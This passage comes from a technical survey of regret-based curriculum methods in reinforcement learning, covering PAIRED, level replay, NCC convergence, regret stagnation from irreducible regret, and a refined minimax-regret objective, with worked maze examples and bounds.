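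The theorem's conditions still limit how often a randomising student fails. If the levels involve no chance, each failure on a solvable level returns at least C less than the best return there, and no success returns more than the best. The probability of failure is therefore at most r*/C. In the five-level example this bound is 20/75, or about 27%, and the actual failure rate is 20%. If all successes give the same return and so do all failures, both bands have zero width. The single successful policy then has zero regret, so r* is 0 and even a randomising student must succeed every time on solvable levels.

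*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) adapts the theorem to imitation learning, in which an agent infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations and then trains on it. Several reward functions may fit the same demonstrations, so the adversary chooses among candidate reward functions instead of levels. *PAGAR* also allows for returns between the bands. For example, if the task is to reach a target state with a probability above 90%, a policy can come close without succeeding.

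Zhou and Li's version requires the bands to be narrow for every candidate reward function that matches the real task. It also requires one policy that succeeds under all of those functions and has a small enough regret under the misleading ones. Under these conditions, they conclude only that the trained policy's return stays out of the failure band. They do not guarantee success for a policy whose return falls between the two bands.

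### How later papers state the result

Some later summaries of the success theorem omit its condition that a single policy must be able to succeed on every solvable level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (January 2026) credits earlier work with showing that a student at equilibrium must be able to solve all solvable environments. Its introduction states no conditions on the rewards or the policies. The background section adds that the environment must satisfy the reward conditions of Dennis and colleagues, and a later passage explains that no return on an unsolvable level may exceed the return for solving a level. None of these passages mentions the single-policy condition.

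The omission matters for the paper's own mazes, because the student sees only part of each maze as it explores. Suppose the goal lies at the end of one of two corridors and the student has time to search only one. Both layouts are solvable, but a student that cannot see the goal from the junction will sometimes fail on at least one of them. With a longer time limit, one policy could search both corridors and succeed in both layouts. The condition therefore has to be checked for each environment and time limit. The paper's experimental comparisons do not depend on this condition, since they measure trained students' performance on test mazes.

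Other papers make narrower claims. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues state only that a regret-maximising teacher leads to a minimax-regret student at equilibrium, a claim that can hold even if no single policy succeeds on every level. Beukman and colleagues say that the student reaches zero regret on every level if it can perform optimally on all of them at once, but they add that this is impossible in some environments.

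*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a corresponding condition in its proof. In SPADE, one language model writes training environments as computer programs and also learns to solve them. The model attaches a hint to each environment, and SPADE estimates regret as the difference between the model's returns with and without the hint. The paper proves that, at an equilibrium in which the solver uses a single policy, that policy is optimal in every valid environment.

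The proof assumes that a solver with the hint always earns exactly the best return available without it, and that a single policy can match that return in every environment without hints. Together, these assumptions imply that some policy is optimal in every environment. A solver that maximises its return must then have zero regret on the environments it receives, and at equilibrium its regret is again zero on all the others.

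These assumptions are most plausible when the solver can see everything it needs. Liu and colleagues describe their generated environments as fully observed, but the prompt for their main game experiments requires hidden state that the solver must uncover over several turns. A hint that reveals this state could let the solver do better than any policy without the hint. The assumptions would then fail, and the difference in returns would include an advantage that training without hints could never remove.

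## When training algorithms obtain the guarantee

The bounds above apply to minimax-regret policies, so a developer gets them only if training produces such a policy or one close to it. Researchers have proved that PAIRED and level replay do this when their players reach a certain kind of equilibrium, but the proofs do not show that training reaches one.

### PAIRED's second agent

PAIRED trains three neural networks together: the student, the antagonist and the adversary. Each round of the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues published has four steps:

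1. The adversary generates a level θ.
2. The student and the antagonist each play several episodes on θ.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the student's.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the student receives the same number with a minus sign.

For step 3, the researchers used the antagonist's best episode and the student's average, which made the adversary's reward less noisy. For step 4, they also tried training both agents on the environment's ordinary reward. In principle this gives each agent the same goal as training on regret, since neither can change the other's return, but a regret reward also rises and falls with the other agent's luck. Students trained on the ordinary reward learned to solve more complex mazes, although PAIRED's success rates on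 the Labyrinth and Maze test levels come from agents trained on regret.

By the main theorem, the student's policy is a minimax-regret policy if two conditions hold. The three players must be in a Nash equilibrium, and the antagonist and the adversary must jointly be a best response to the student. The second condition means that no other combination of a level and an antagonist policy would produce a higher estimated regret against this student.

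The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as one player. Against a student policy π, this combined player does best to choose the level where π has the most regret, together with the best policy for that level. Its payoff is then

max over θ and π_A of [U_θ(π_A) − U_θ(π)] = max over θ of Regret_θ(π)

Only two players remain, and their game is zero-sum, so the student's equilibrium strategy is a minimax-regret policy.

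At equilibrium in the T-mazes, the goal is on each side half the time. A combined player chooses the maze and the turn together, so it always turns towards the goal and earns 1. But a separate antagonist sees the same corridor as the student. If the adversary randomises the goal's position on its own, both the antagonist and the student earn 0 on average, so the estimated regret is 0 although the true regret is 1. If the adversary always puts the goal on the left and the antagonist always turns left, the student learns to turn left too, and the adversary and antagonist would then gain by both switching to the right. In this game, no equilibrium between separately randomising players meets the theorem's second condition.

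The antagonist would need either some information that the student lacks about the level or separate training on each level. Dennis and colleagues introduce their regret estimate with an antagonist trained to optimality on one fixed level, but their algorithm trains a single antagonist across all the levels the adversary generates.

### Equilibrium without coordination

If the antagonist and the adversary do not coordinate, a Nash equilibrium guarantees only that the student's return is at least as high as the antagonist's on every level, meaning that the estimated regret is never positive. The student could always bring the estimated regret to 0 by copying the antagonist's policy, so at equilibrium the estimate is at most 0 on the adversary's levels. The adversary chooses the levels with the highest estimated regret, so the estimate cannot be positive on any other level.

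The student's regret never exceeds the antagonist's, so the value of this result depends entirely on the antagonist. The student has a minimax-regret policy if the antagonist does, but it may be useless if the antagonist is.

Suppose that both agents stand still in every maze and the adversary always seals off the goal. Each player can then consider changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs:

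| Player that changes | New strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Searches for the goal | It cannot reach the goal and still earns 0 |
| Antagonist | Searches for the goal | It cannot reach the goal and still earns 0 |
| Adversary | Builds an open room | Both agents stand still, so the estimated regret is still 0 |

No player gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The student's return equals the antagonist's on every level, yet the student fails every maze it could have solved. Players can gain only by changing their strategies together. If the adversary builds an open room and the antagonist walks to the goal, the pair gains about 0.95. Requiring a joint best response therefore excludes this equilibrium.

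Agents in training also act at random some of the time, so an idle pair would eventually reach a goal by chance. The resulting reward would train the adversary to build more solvable mazes. How soon this happens depends on how many solvable mazes the adversary produces before it receives any reward. Dennis and colleagues suspect that impossible mazes hindered the adversary that filled the maze tile by tile, but they don't report how many it produced.

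They also tested two variants without a fixed antagonist. In one, two agents play each level and the better one serves as the antagonist. The other uses populations of agents and adversaries, and estimates regret as the best agent's return minus the population's average. Students trained with either variant solved less complex mazes than PAIRED's students. On the hard test mazes, both variants did worse than PAIRED but better than domain randomisation and return minimisation.

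The researchers take this to mean that coordination matters. But the variants also estimate regret differently, so the comparison does not establish that coordination is the cause. CoDE, the web-navigation method with a difficulty budget, also compares the best agent with a population average, and it did far better than PAIRED on its test websites.

### Level replay as a game with two teachers

Level replay takes levels from a random generator and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer, so it needs neither an antagonist nor a learned adversary. The original method, prioritized level replay (PLR), generates a new level with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one from the buffer. In both cases, the student trains on the level and PLR updates the level's score. When the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level that PLR is least likely to replay, but only if the new level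 has a higher score.

The chance of replaying stored level i combines two considerations:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × P_score(i) + ρ × P_stale(i)

P_score favours levels with high scores. P_stale favours levels that the student has not played for a long time, because scores go out of date as the student changes. The parameter ρ sets the balance between them.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes PAIRED and PLR as special cases of dual curriculum design, in which one teacher generates levels and another selects from existing ones. PAIRED has a learned generator and no selector, while PLR has a random generator and a selector. Domain randomisation has only the random generator.

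In the corresponding game, teacher 1 supplies the level with probability p and teacher 2 supplies it with probability 1 − p. Each teacher has its own objective, and the student maximises its average return over the mixture. The main theorem states that an equilibrium of this three-player game is close to an equilibrium of a simpler game between the student and a single teacher. "Close" means that no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone. If the two teachers' payoffs never differ by more than B, the values of ε are:

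| Objective of the single teacher | ε |
|---|---|
| Teacher 1's objective | 2B(1 − p) |
| Teacher 2's objective | 2Bp |
| The two objectives, weighted by p and 1 − p | 2Bp(1 − p) |

A teacher that supplies nearly all the levels largely determines what the student learns, so ε is small for that teacher's objective. The proof also uses B to bound how much a policy's return can differ between levels, so B must be large enough for both purposes.

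### How much harm random levels can do

PLR trains on a mixture of replayed and random levels. To analyse it, Jiang and colleagues let teacher 1 maximise regret and teacher 2 choose at random. If every return lies between B⁻ and B⁺, they conclude that the student's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the smallest possible value, r*. The inequality printed in the paper is

worst-case regret ≥ r* − 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

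This is true of every policy, including one that has never trained, because no policy can have a worst-case regret below r*. A useful guarantee needs an upper limit:

worst-case regret ≤ r* + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

This upper limit follows from the theorem's proof in three steps:

1. On the regret-maximising teacher's levels, the student's return is at most 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) below the best that any one policy could earn on them.
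2. A minimax-regret policy has an average regret of at most r* on those levels, so the student's regret there is at most r* + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p).
3. The teacher has chosen the levels where the student's regret is largest, so its regret is no higher anywhere else.

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1. If 50% of the training levels are random, the limit on regret is r* + 1, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. With 5% random levels, the limit is r* + 0.1.

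A more direct argument gives a tighter limit. Let W be the student's worst-case regret. A share p of its training levels have a regret of W and the others have a regret of at least 0, so its average regret in training is at least pW. A minimax-regret policy would average at most r* on the same mixture. At equilibrium no policy has a lower average regret on the mixture than the student, so pW cannot exceed r*, and

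W ≤ r*/p

| Share of random levels | Limit from the theorem | Limit r*/p | Limit r*/p if r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | r* + 1 | 2r* | 0.40 |
| 5% | r* + 0.1 | 1.05r* | 0.21 |

If one policy can be optimal on every level, r* is 0, and W is also 0 for any share of random levels below 100%. At equilibrium, random levels therefore do harm only when the student has to trade performance on one level against performance on another.

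An example in the paper's appendix has such a trade-off. It confirms that the error to worry about is regret above r*. With suitable numbers and half the training levels chosen at random, the returns are:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Each of 99 other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| D | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

A student that picks A or B with equal probability has a maximum regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. But suppose the regret-maximising teacher picks level 1 or 2 with equal probability while the random teacher draws from all 101 levels. Policies C and D then average 0.26 over the training mixture, and A and B average about 0.255. At equilibrium the student picks C or D with equal probability. On level 1 it earns 0.26 out of a possible 1, so its regret is 0.74, which is 0.24 above r* and within both upper limits.

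The paper uses the symbol p in two ways. In the theorem and the corollary, p is the share of levels from the regret-maximising teacher, so the guarantee is exact when p = 1. Just after the corollary, the paper recommends setting p to 0, but there p is the share of newly generated levels. Both settings rule out training on random levels.

### Why robust replay trains on less data

PLR⊥, the robust version of level replay, follows this recommendation. The student still plays new random levels so that the program can score them, but the program updates the student only on replayed levels. If the replayed levels maximise regret and training reaches equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is r*. This method takes extra simulation time because, when half of all episodes are replays, the other half serve only to find levels.

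Jiang and colleagues also added replay to PAIRED and called the result REPAIRED. PAIRED's adversary still generates new levels, but the student and antagonist each have a buffer and train only on replayed levels. Both teachers, the adversary and the replay mechanism, maximise regret, so an equilibrium of this game again gives a minimax-regret student.

The researchers compared the methods in mazes and in a car-racing simulator. In the mazes, the generator could place up to 25 wall blocks, and each method trained for 250 million steps. In the simulator, the levels were closed tracks defined by up to 12 control points, and the tests used copies of 20 Formula One circuits. A complete lap earned 1,000 points, minus 0.1 for each time step. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

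| Method | Mean return on eight test mazes | Mean return on 20 racing circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Return minimisation | 0.0 | not tested |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 | 341 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| PLR⊥ | 0.6 | 534 |

The racing result is stronger evidence than the maze result that training on less data helps. In racing, PLR⊥ scored higher than PLR by a statistically significant margin after the same amount of simulation and half as many updates. In the mazes, the scores of 0.6 and 0.5 after equal simulation each have a standard error of about 0.1, so the difference may be due to chance. PLR⊥ did significantly better in the mazes when both methods had made the same number of updates, but in that comparison it trained for 500 million steps, reaching 0.7.

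The advantage also depended on the generator. With a limit of 50 blocks, random mazes were complex enough that domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved almost all the test mazes after 500 million steps. PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation here. This affects how to interpret PAIRED's original results because, according to Jiang and colleagues, the domain-randomisation baseline in that comparison placed only 25 blocks, while PAIRED's adversary could place up to 50.

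PAIRED, REPAIRED and PLR⊥ all have a minimax-regret guarantee at equilibrium, but their racing scores were 19, 293 and 534 respectively. PAIRED's adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the student. The tracks became simpler, and the student eventually drove badly even on easy ones. At equilibrium, the student would do at least as well as the antagonist on every track, so PAIRED's training had not reached equilibrium.

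PLR⊥ also differs from the game in the proof. Its buffer holds only levels that the random generator proposed, and its scores are estimates. In the racing experiments ρ was 0.7, so 70% of the replay probability depended on how long ago the student had last driven a track rather than on the track's score. The Formula One circuits are too complex to describe with 12 control points, so they lie outside the level space, and a regret bound would not have covered them even at an exact equilibrium.

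Later work gives mixed support to the advice to drop random levels. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that methods that select high-scoring levels tend to work best when the student also trains on some unfiltered random levels. This is consistent with the equilibrium argument, because random levels may help the student learn even if they shift the equilibrium away from the minimax-regret policy.

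### Why alternating updates can cycle

An equilibrium guarantee is of little use if the players keep circling the equilibrium. The T-maze game, which has the structure of matching pennies, shows how this can happen even with small, gradual updates. Let p now be the probability that the student turns left and q the probability that the goal is on the left. The student's expected regret is

1 − 4(p − ½)(q − ½)

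The student lowers its regret by raising p whenever q is above ½. The adversary raises the regret by lowering q whenever p is above ½. Suppose they take turns, each moving its own probability along the slope of this formula with a learning rate of 0.25. Each move then equals the other player's current distance from ½:

| Round | Student turns left | Goal on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 50% |
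| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% |
| 6 | 70% | 50% |

After six rounds both players return to where they started, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Both probabilities average 50% over the cycle, which is the equilibrium, but the student does not settle at it. If training stops in round 6, the student's largest regret is 1.4, compared with 1 at equilibrium. A lower learning rate slows the cycle but does not end it. If both players move at the same time instead of taking turns, the swings grow.

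Jiang and colleagues saw a mild oscillation of this kind when they trained PAIRED in mazes. The adversary's return fell as the student adapted, until the adversary found new mazes that favoured the antagonist. Jiang and colleagues note that their theorems do not guarantee convergence for any of the methods. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge.

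### An algorithm with a proof of convergence

Monette and colleagues argue that the earlier proofs analyse a simpler game than the one played in training. In that game, players randomise over a finite list of strategies, and the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. In PAIRED, the student and the adversary are neural networks, and the payoff is a complicated function of their weights. The minimax theorem does not apply to such functions in general, and gradient methods may never converge.

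Their solution is to simplify the adversary. It no longer generates levels with a network but assigns a probability yᵢ to each of N levels in a fixed buffer. The student and the adversary then play

min over x of max over y of [ Σ yᵢsᵢ(x) + αH(y) ]

Here x is the weights of the student's network and sᵢ(x) is its regret on level i. H(y) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ is the entropy of the adversary's distribution, which is larger when the adversary spreads its probability more evenly. The positive number α sets how much the entropy counts.

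For a fixed student, the entropy term makes the objective strongly concave in y, so it has a single maximum that the adversary can find by gradient ascent. The objective is still nonconvex in x, so a student using gradient descent may end up in a poor local minimum. The entropy term also damps the swings in the T-maze example. With α = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, after six rounds the student turns left about 53% of the time and the goal is on the left about 47% of the time.

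The algorithm, which the researchers call NCC (nonconvex-concave optimisation), repeats these steps:

1. It samples a batch of levels according to the adversary's probabilities.
2. It scores the current student on every level in the buffer.
3. It takes a small gradient step that improves the student on the sampled levels.
4. It raises the probabilities of high-scoring levels, allows for the entropy term, and adjusts the results so that they add up to 1.

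The adversary's learning rate must be much higher than the student's, so that the adversary can stay close to its best distribution while the student changes slowly.

The theorem promises that NCC will find a stationary point. At some point during training, the student's weights x will satisfy

‖∇ₓ max over y of f(x, y)‖ < ε

where f is the objective above. The left side measures how steeply the regularised worst case changes as the weights change, so no small adjustment to the weights would improve it quickly.

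A stationary point need not be a global solution. The paper's introduction describes the result as a locally optimal policy, but a small gradient does not establish even local optimality. For example, a network that almost always chooses to stand still has a very small gradient, because slight changes to its weights hardly alter its behaviour. It could satisfy the theorem's condition while failing nearly every maze, so the previous section's bound on regret does not follow from the theorem. The theorem also covers only the best policy that training visits, and Monette and colleagues leave the convergence of the final policy to future work.

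The entropy term has a price even when the student finds a global solution. The adversary's best distribution makes each level's probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/α). With α = 0.05, it selects a level with a regret of 0.6 about seven times as often as one with a regret of 0.5, instead of selecting only the worse one. Since the entropy cannot exceed log N, a student that minimises the regularised objective could have a worst-case regret as high as

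r* + α log N

In the maze experiments that used regret as the score, N was 4,000 and α was 0.032, which allows an excess of up to 0.27 in an environment with returns between 0 and 1. Here r* also refers only to the levels in the buffer. Reducing α lowers this limit on the excess, but the number of training rounds in the theorem contains terms in 1/α and 1/α², so halving α can quadruple that number, or increase it further if the objective also becomes less smooth.

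The proof requires a fixed buffer of levels, simple gradient steps, and a smooth policy that gives every action at least a minimum probability. It also requires a zero-sum score, such as exact regret or negative return. The practical version relaxes these conditions because the strict version performed worse. It can add new levels to the buffer, use other scores, and train the student with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

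They tested the practical version in three environments, with ten training runs for each method:

- **Minigrid.** These are mazes with 60 walls, where a program can calculate the exact regret. NCC with regret as its score improved on earlier methods on the test mazes, and it had a clear lead on the hardest solvable ones. This experiment is the closest to the theory, although it used a changing buffer.
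- **XLand-Minigrid.** This is a collection of grid tasks with varying rules and goals. NCC had its largest advantage here, but only when it scored levels by learnability, the student's success rate multiplied by its failure rate. If the student's success rate rises from 20% to 50%, its return and the adversary's score both rise, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the theorem does not apply. The published settings also list α = 0 for this environment, which removes the strong concavity.
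- **Craftax.** In this survival game, NCC with a generalised learnability score did better than the strongest earlier curriculum method. An existing selection method performed about as well when it used the same score, so the improvement probably came from the score and not from the new optimisation method.

Scoring the whole buffer also takes time. In Craftax, a training run with NCC and the learnability score took about 5.6 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for level replay.

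## How training stalls on regret that cannot be reduced

Training can reach an exact equilibrium and still produce a student that fails tasks it could easily have learned. Beukman and colleagues show this by letting the adversary choose between the pair of T-shaped mazes, where the student cannot see which way to turn, and a set of ordinary mazes. A single policy can solve all the ordinary mazes, and in each one the student earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

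In the T-mazes, the student's largest regret is 1 if it turns left half the time and higher for any other mix of turns. In an ordinary maze, its regret cannot exceed 0.9, because no policy earns more than 0.9 and the student never earns less than 0. The smallest achievable worst-case regret, r*, is therefore 1. Any student that turns left half the time in the T-mazes achieves it, however badly it does in the ordinary mazes.

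| Student | Regret, goal on the left | Regret, goal on the right | Regret in ordinary mazes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left half the time, solves every ordinary maze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turns left half the time, fails every ordinary maze | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Always turns left, solves every ordinary maze | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Minimax regret ranks the first two students equally and the third below both. But if 98 of 100 mazes are ordinary and the other two are the T-mazes, the first and third students both earn 0.88 on average, while the second earns 0.

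At equilibrium, the adversary picks each T-maze half the time and never picks an ordinary maze. An adversary that always picks the level with the highest regret would avoid ordinary mazes even before equilibrium. Whatever the student does, at least one T-maze has a regret of 1 or more, so an ordinary maze never has the highest regret.

Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation and divide it into two parts:

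1. The minimax-regret game is indifferent to which minimax-regret policy the student ends up with. Chance and the student's initial weights typically decide.
2. Once the student has reached such a policy, it stops improving on levels that the adversary does not play.

The adversary has no incentive to play ordinary mazes, because their regret is already below the maximum. If it kept playing them, the indifference would matter less, because a student that maximises its return would still learn to solve them.

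### Regret that no student can remove

Abdel Sadek and colleagues split the student's average regret over a distribution of levels into two terms. The first is the gap between the student's average return and the best average return a single policy could achieve on that distribution. Training can close this gap. The second is the irreducible regret, which is the average regret that the best single policy would still have.

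| Levels | Reducible regret | Irreducible regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both T-mazes, half the time each | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary mazes that the student always fails | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The adversary's reward is the total, so it prefers the T-mazes, although the student can improve only in the ordinary mazes.

Irreducible regret belongs to a mixture of levels and not to a single level. If the goal is always on the left, a student can learn to turn left and have no regret. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) derives a formula for a choice between two actions when some of the relevant facts are hidden. In terms of regret, the result is

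irreducible regret = min(average regret of always taking action 1, average regret of always taking action 2)

Suppose the goal is on the left with probability w. Always turning left has an average regret of 2(1 − w), and always turning right has an average regret of 2w. The irreducible regret is the smaller of the two:

| Probability that the goal is on the left | Irreducible regret |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
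| 90% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 |

The adversary therefore gets the most irreducible regret from an even mixture. The two turns then have the same average return, so neither is a better choice for the student. The formula also shows that irreducible regret is above zero whenever each action is strictly better in some case that is possible given what the student observes. This holds even if the cases are not equally likely and the differences in return are small.

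The T-mazes have the highest regret, but the student has nothing more to learn from them. They are an exception to many descriptions of UED, which treat regret as a measure of how much the student can still learn. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, for example, describes the levels with the highest regret as challenging but solvable, and therefore highly effective for learning.

### When stagnation occurs

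Irreducible regret alone does not stall training. If the T-mazes were the only levels, a student that turned left half the time would have nothing left to learn. According to Beukman and colleagues, training stalls only if there are also other levels that the student can distinguish from those with irreducible regret, and on which its regret is lower but still reducible.

The first condition ensures that the student could have made the lost improvement without doing worse elsewhere. An ordinary maze looks different from a T-maze, so the student can learn to solve it without changing how it behaves at the T-junction. Suppose a third T-maze looked the same as the other two and had its goal on the left. Turning left more often would help in the third maze but increase the regret in the maze with the goal on the right. The student would face a trade-off, and the minimax-regret policy would already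 be a reasonable compromise.

The second condition does not determine how far the student gets before training stalls. In the maze example, the student never starts on the ordinary mazes. In other cases it makes some progress first, as in an example with simulated customers.

Suppose each customer has a broken kettle and wants one of four things: a refund, a replacement, a repair or store credit. The agent gets a reward of 1 for providing the right one and 0 otherwise. Some customers say what they want, but the agent still has to learn which form to fill in. The others all send the same complaint and answer every question with "just sort it out". The simulator has already set what each of these customers wants, but the agent never finds out.

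As in the earlier example with four departments, the agent gets the right outcome for at least one of the silent customers no more than 25% of the time, so its regret with that customer is at least 0.75. An untrained agent that fails every customer who states a preference has a regret of 1 with each of them, so the adversary sends these customers at first and the agent improves. Once the agent serves each of them correctly more than 25% of the time, its regret with them falls below 0.75, and the adversary sends only silent customers from then on. The agent's success rate with customers who state a preference stops at a little over 25%, although more training could have brought it close to 100%.

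With two possible preferences instead of four, progress would stop just above 50%, and with ten it would stop just above 10%. More hidden possibilities therefore make training stall earlier, even though all successes are worth the same. A developer could prevent this by having the simulated customer reveal the preference when asked, as long as asking lowers the reward only slightly. Developers can look for customers whose scenario contains a fact that affects the reward but that the customer will never disclose.

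*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves a similar limit for an assistant that must infer a user's preference from their actions. If there is one more preference than actions to signal them with, an adversary can keep choosing a preference that the assistant identifies at most half the time. With three preferences and two signals, the user and the assistant earn at most ½ per round on average, while in hindsight they could have averaged ⅔. No learning algorithm can remove this loss. The paper sums regret over many rounds relative to this hindsight benchmark. Compared with an assistant that knows each preference and earns 1 per round, the loss would be at least ½ per round.

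### Random events and the definition of a level

Chance can also create irreducible regret, depending on what the developer counts as part of a level. Suppose a company has two payment systems, and exactly one, chosen at random, works at any time. An agent has time to try only one. If the level specifies the customer but leaves the working system to chance, even the best policy for that level succeeds only half the time, so an agent that also succeeds half the time has no regret.

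If the level also includes the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, the seed determines which system works. The best policy for that level always chooses the right system and earns 1, so the same agent now has an irreducible regret of 0.5. Beukman and colleagues suggest including the seed in the level as one way to adapt their remedy to environments with random events. This makes each level deterministic, but it can also count losses caused by bad luck as regret.

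Monette and colleagues give an example in which returns range from 0 to 1 and the student cannot raise its return above 0.7, so its regret stays at 0.3 or more. That bound is correct only if some policy could earn 1 on that level. If chance limits every policy to 0.7, the student's regret is measured against 0.7 and can fall to 0.

### Why a slower or more random adversary only softens the problem

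If the adversary changes its choices slowly, the student can practise ordinary mazes before they disappear from training. Suppose the adversary starts with equal weights on all levels and, after each round, multiplies each level's weight by exp(η × regret), where η is its learning rate. After t rounds, at least one T-maze has at least exp(0.1ηt) times the weight of any ordinary maze. This ratio reaches about 22,000 within 1,000 rounds when η = 0.1 and within 10,000 rounds when η = 0.01. The slower adversary delays the stall, perhaps long enough for the student to learn the ordinary mazes, but it still ends up choosing the T-mazes.

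An entropy bonus, like the one Monette and colleagues use in NCC, keeps every level's probability above zero. In principle this solves the problem at equilibrium. The student can distinguish ordinary mazes from T-mazes, so if it maximised its return, it would solve the ordinary ones however rarely they appeared. But when ordinary mazes are rare, the student takes a long time to learn to solve them.

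Suppose there are two T-mazes and 98 ordinary mazes, and the adversary chooses each level with a probability proportional to exp(regret/α), with α = 0.05. If the student has the same success rate in all the ordinary mazes, they make up the following share of training:

| Success rate in ordinary mazes | Regret in ordinary mazes | Ordinary mazes' share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 87% |
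| 22% | 0.70 | 11% |
| 33% | 0.60 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.08% |

The student practises ordinary mazes less as it gets better at them, while the regret in the T-mazes stays at 1. By the time the student solves half the ordinary mazes, only about one in 1,200 training episodes uses an ordinary maze.

A larger α slows this decline. With α = 0.5, ordinary mazes would still make up 87% of training after the student had mastered all of them. But the adversary's choices would then be close to domain randomisation, and most would be mazes with no regret at all. The α log N bound on excess worst-case regret would also rise to 2.3, more than the largest regret possible in these mazes.

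Ordinary mazes' share of training also depends on how many T-mazes are in the buffer. In Beukman and colleagues' maze experiments, the generator drew random boundaries around each T-maze, so the buffer could hold many T-mazes that counted as different levels but played identically. If half of the 100 levels in the example were T-mazes and α were 0.05, ordinary mazes would get 12% of training at the start and only 0.25% by the time the student solved 22% of them.

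Level replay already adds some variety by returning to levels the student has not played recently, but only if they are still in the buffer. Beukman and colleagues gave time since last play a weight of 30% when choosing levels, and robust level replay still trained almost exclusively on T-mazes. The robust variant also does not train on random levels, which would have given the student regular practice in ordinary mazes.

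A minimum probability for each level, which Monette and colleagues use in their convergence proof, would prevent the share from falling towards zero. A minimum of 0.1% would reserve at least 9.8% of training for the 98 ordinary mazes. However, the minimum would be the same for a maze the student had mastered as for one it always failed. Beukman and colleagues conclude that, when regret does not correspond to what the student can learn, choosing levels by regret will remain inefficient even with a slower or more random adversary.

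### Evidence from environments not built to show the problem

Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce irreducible regret. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some, one policy can do well on every level, so there is no irreducible regret. In others, the methods estimate regret inaccurately, which makes stagnation less of a problem.

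The first reason probably applies to most standard mazes, because the student sees only part of the maze and may search the wrong corridor first. But with the reward that Dennis and colleagues used and a limit of 250 steps, a 20-step detour lowers the return by only 0.072. Failing a maze with a short path to the goal lowers it by nearly 1, so mazes that the student cannot yet solve usually have more regret than those it can solve after some exploring.

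The second reason depends on how regret is estimated. PAIRED's antagonist cannot see the goal in the T-mazes either, so the estimated regret there is 0 when the goal's position is random, and the adversary gets no reward for choosing these levels. If the estimate is instead based on the student's highest return so far, one lucky turn in a T-maze raises that return to 1, and the estimate stays at 1 if the student keeps earning 0 on average.

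Reports of stagnation appear to be rare outside environments designed to show it. Monette and colleagues (2025) cite the problem as a reason to look for alternatives to regret, but their own Minigrid results do not show it. Exact regret worked best as a score on the hardest solvable mazes, so accurate regret does not necessarily stall training when the student sees only part of each level. This was not a strict test, however, because their adversary also had an entropy bonus.

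*ROTATE* (2025) trains an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, and in each round a generator creates new teammates with which the agent has high regret. Some of this regret could be irreducible, because the agent first has to find out how each teammate behaves. But in most tasks the highest regret in each round fell as training went on, which is indirect evidence that the agent could reduce much of it. The evidence is limited, because the generator starts from scratch in every round and may not have had enough time to find the teammates with which the agent has the highest regret. The method also requires teammates to remain cooperative, which limits how high regret can get.

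Beukman and colleagues expect this stalling to matter more as estimates of regret improve and developers apply UED to more complex environments. Training for language models already uses scores that could be vulnerable to it. *Frontier Learning* (2026) chooses reasoning problems by a form of regret. A problem that the model always fails scores 0, and one that it sometimes solves scores 1 minus the model's success rate on it. The paper treats a positive score as a sign that the model can still learn from the problem, and it relies on scores falling as the model improves.

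That works if each problem contains the information needed to solve it. But suppose a problem has four equally likely answers and leaves out the fact that decides between them. The model guesses correctly 25% of the time, so the score stays at 0.75 however long it trains. Each lucky guess still changes the model's weights, but these changes cancel out on average.

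## A stricter objective that keeps improving the remaining levels

Minimax regret ranks two students equally if both turn left or right at random in the T-mazes, even if one solves every ordinary maze and the other solves none. Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP), which prefers the student that solves the ordinary mazes. Training begins with the usual minimax-regret game. The student then keeps its behaviour on the levels the adversary chose, the adversary loses access to those levels, and the two play again on the rest. They repeat this until no levels are left.

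### How the refined game works

A trajectory is the sequence of what the student has observed and done so far in an episode. It is realisable under a policy π and a set of levels Θ′ if it can occur when the student follows π on at least one of those levels. For a student that turns left or right with equal probability in the T-mazes, the realisable trajectories are the walk up the corridor and a turn to either side. A trajectory that starts with the opening view of an ordinary maze is not realisable, because no T-maze starts with that view.

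The refined game places one restriction on each player:

- After any trajectory that is realisable under π and Θ′, the student must act exactly as π would. After any other trajectory, it can take any action.
- The adversary can choose only levels outside Θ′. Its reward is still the student's regret.

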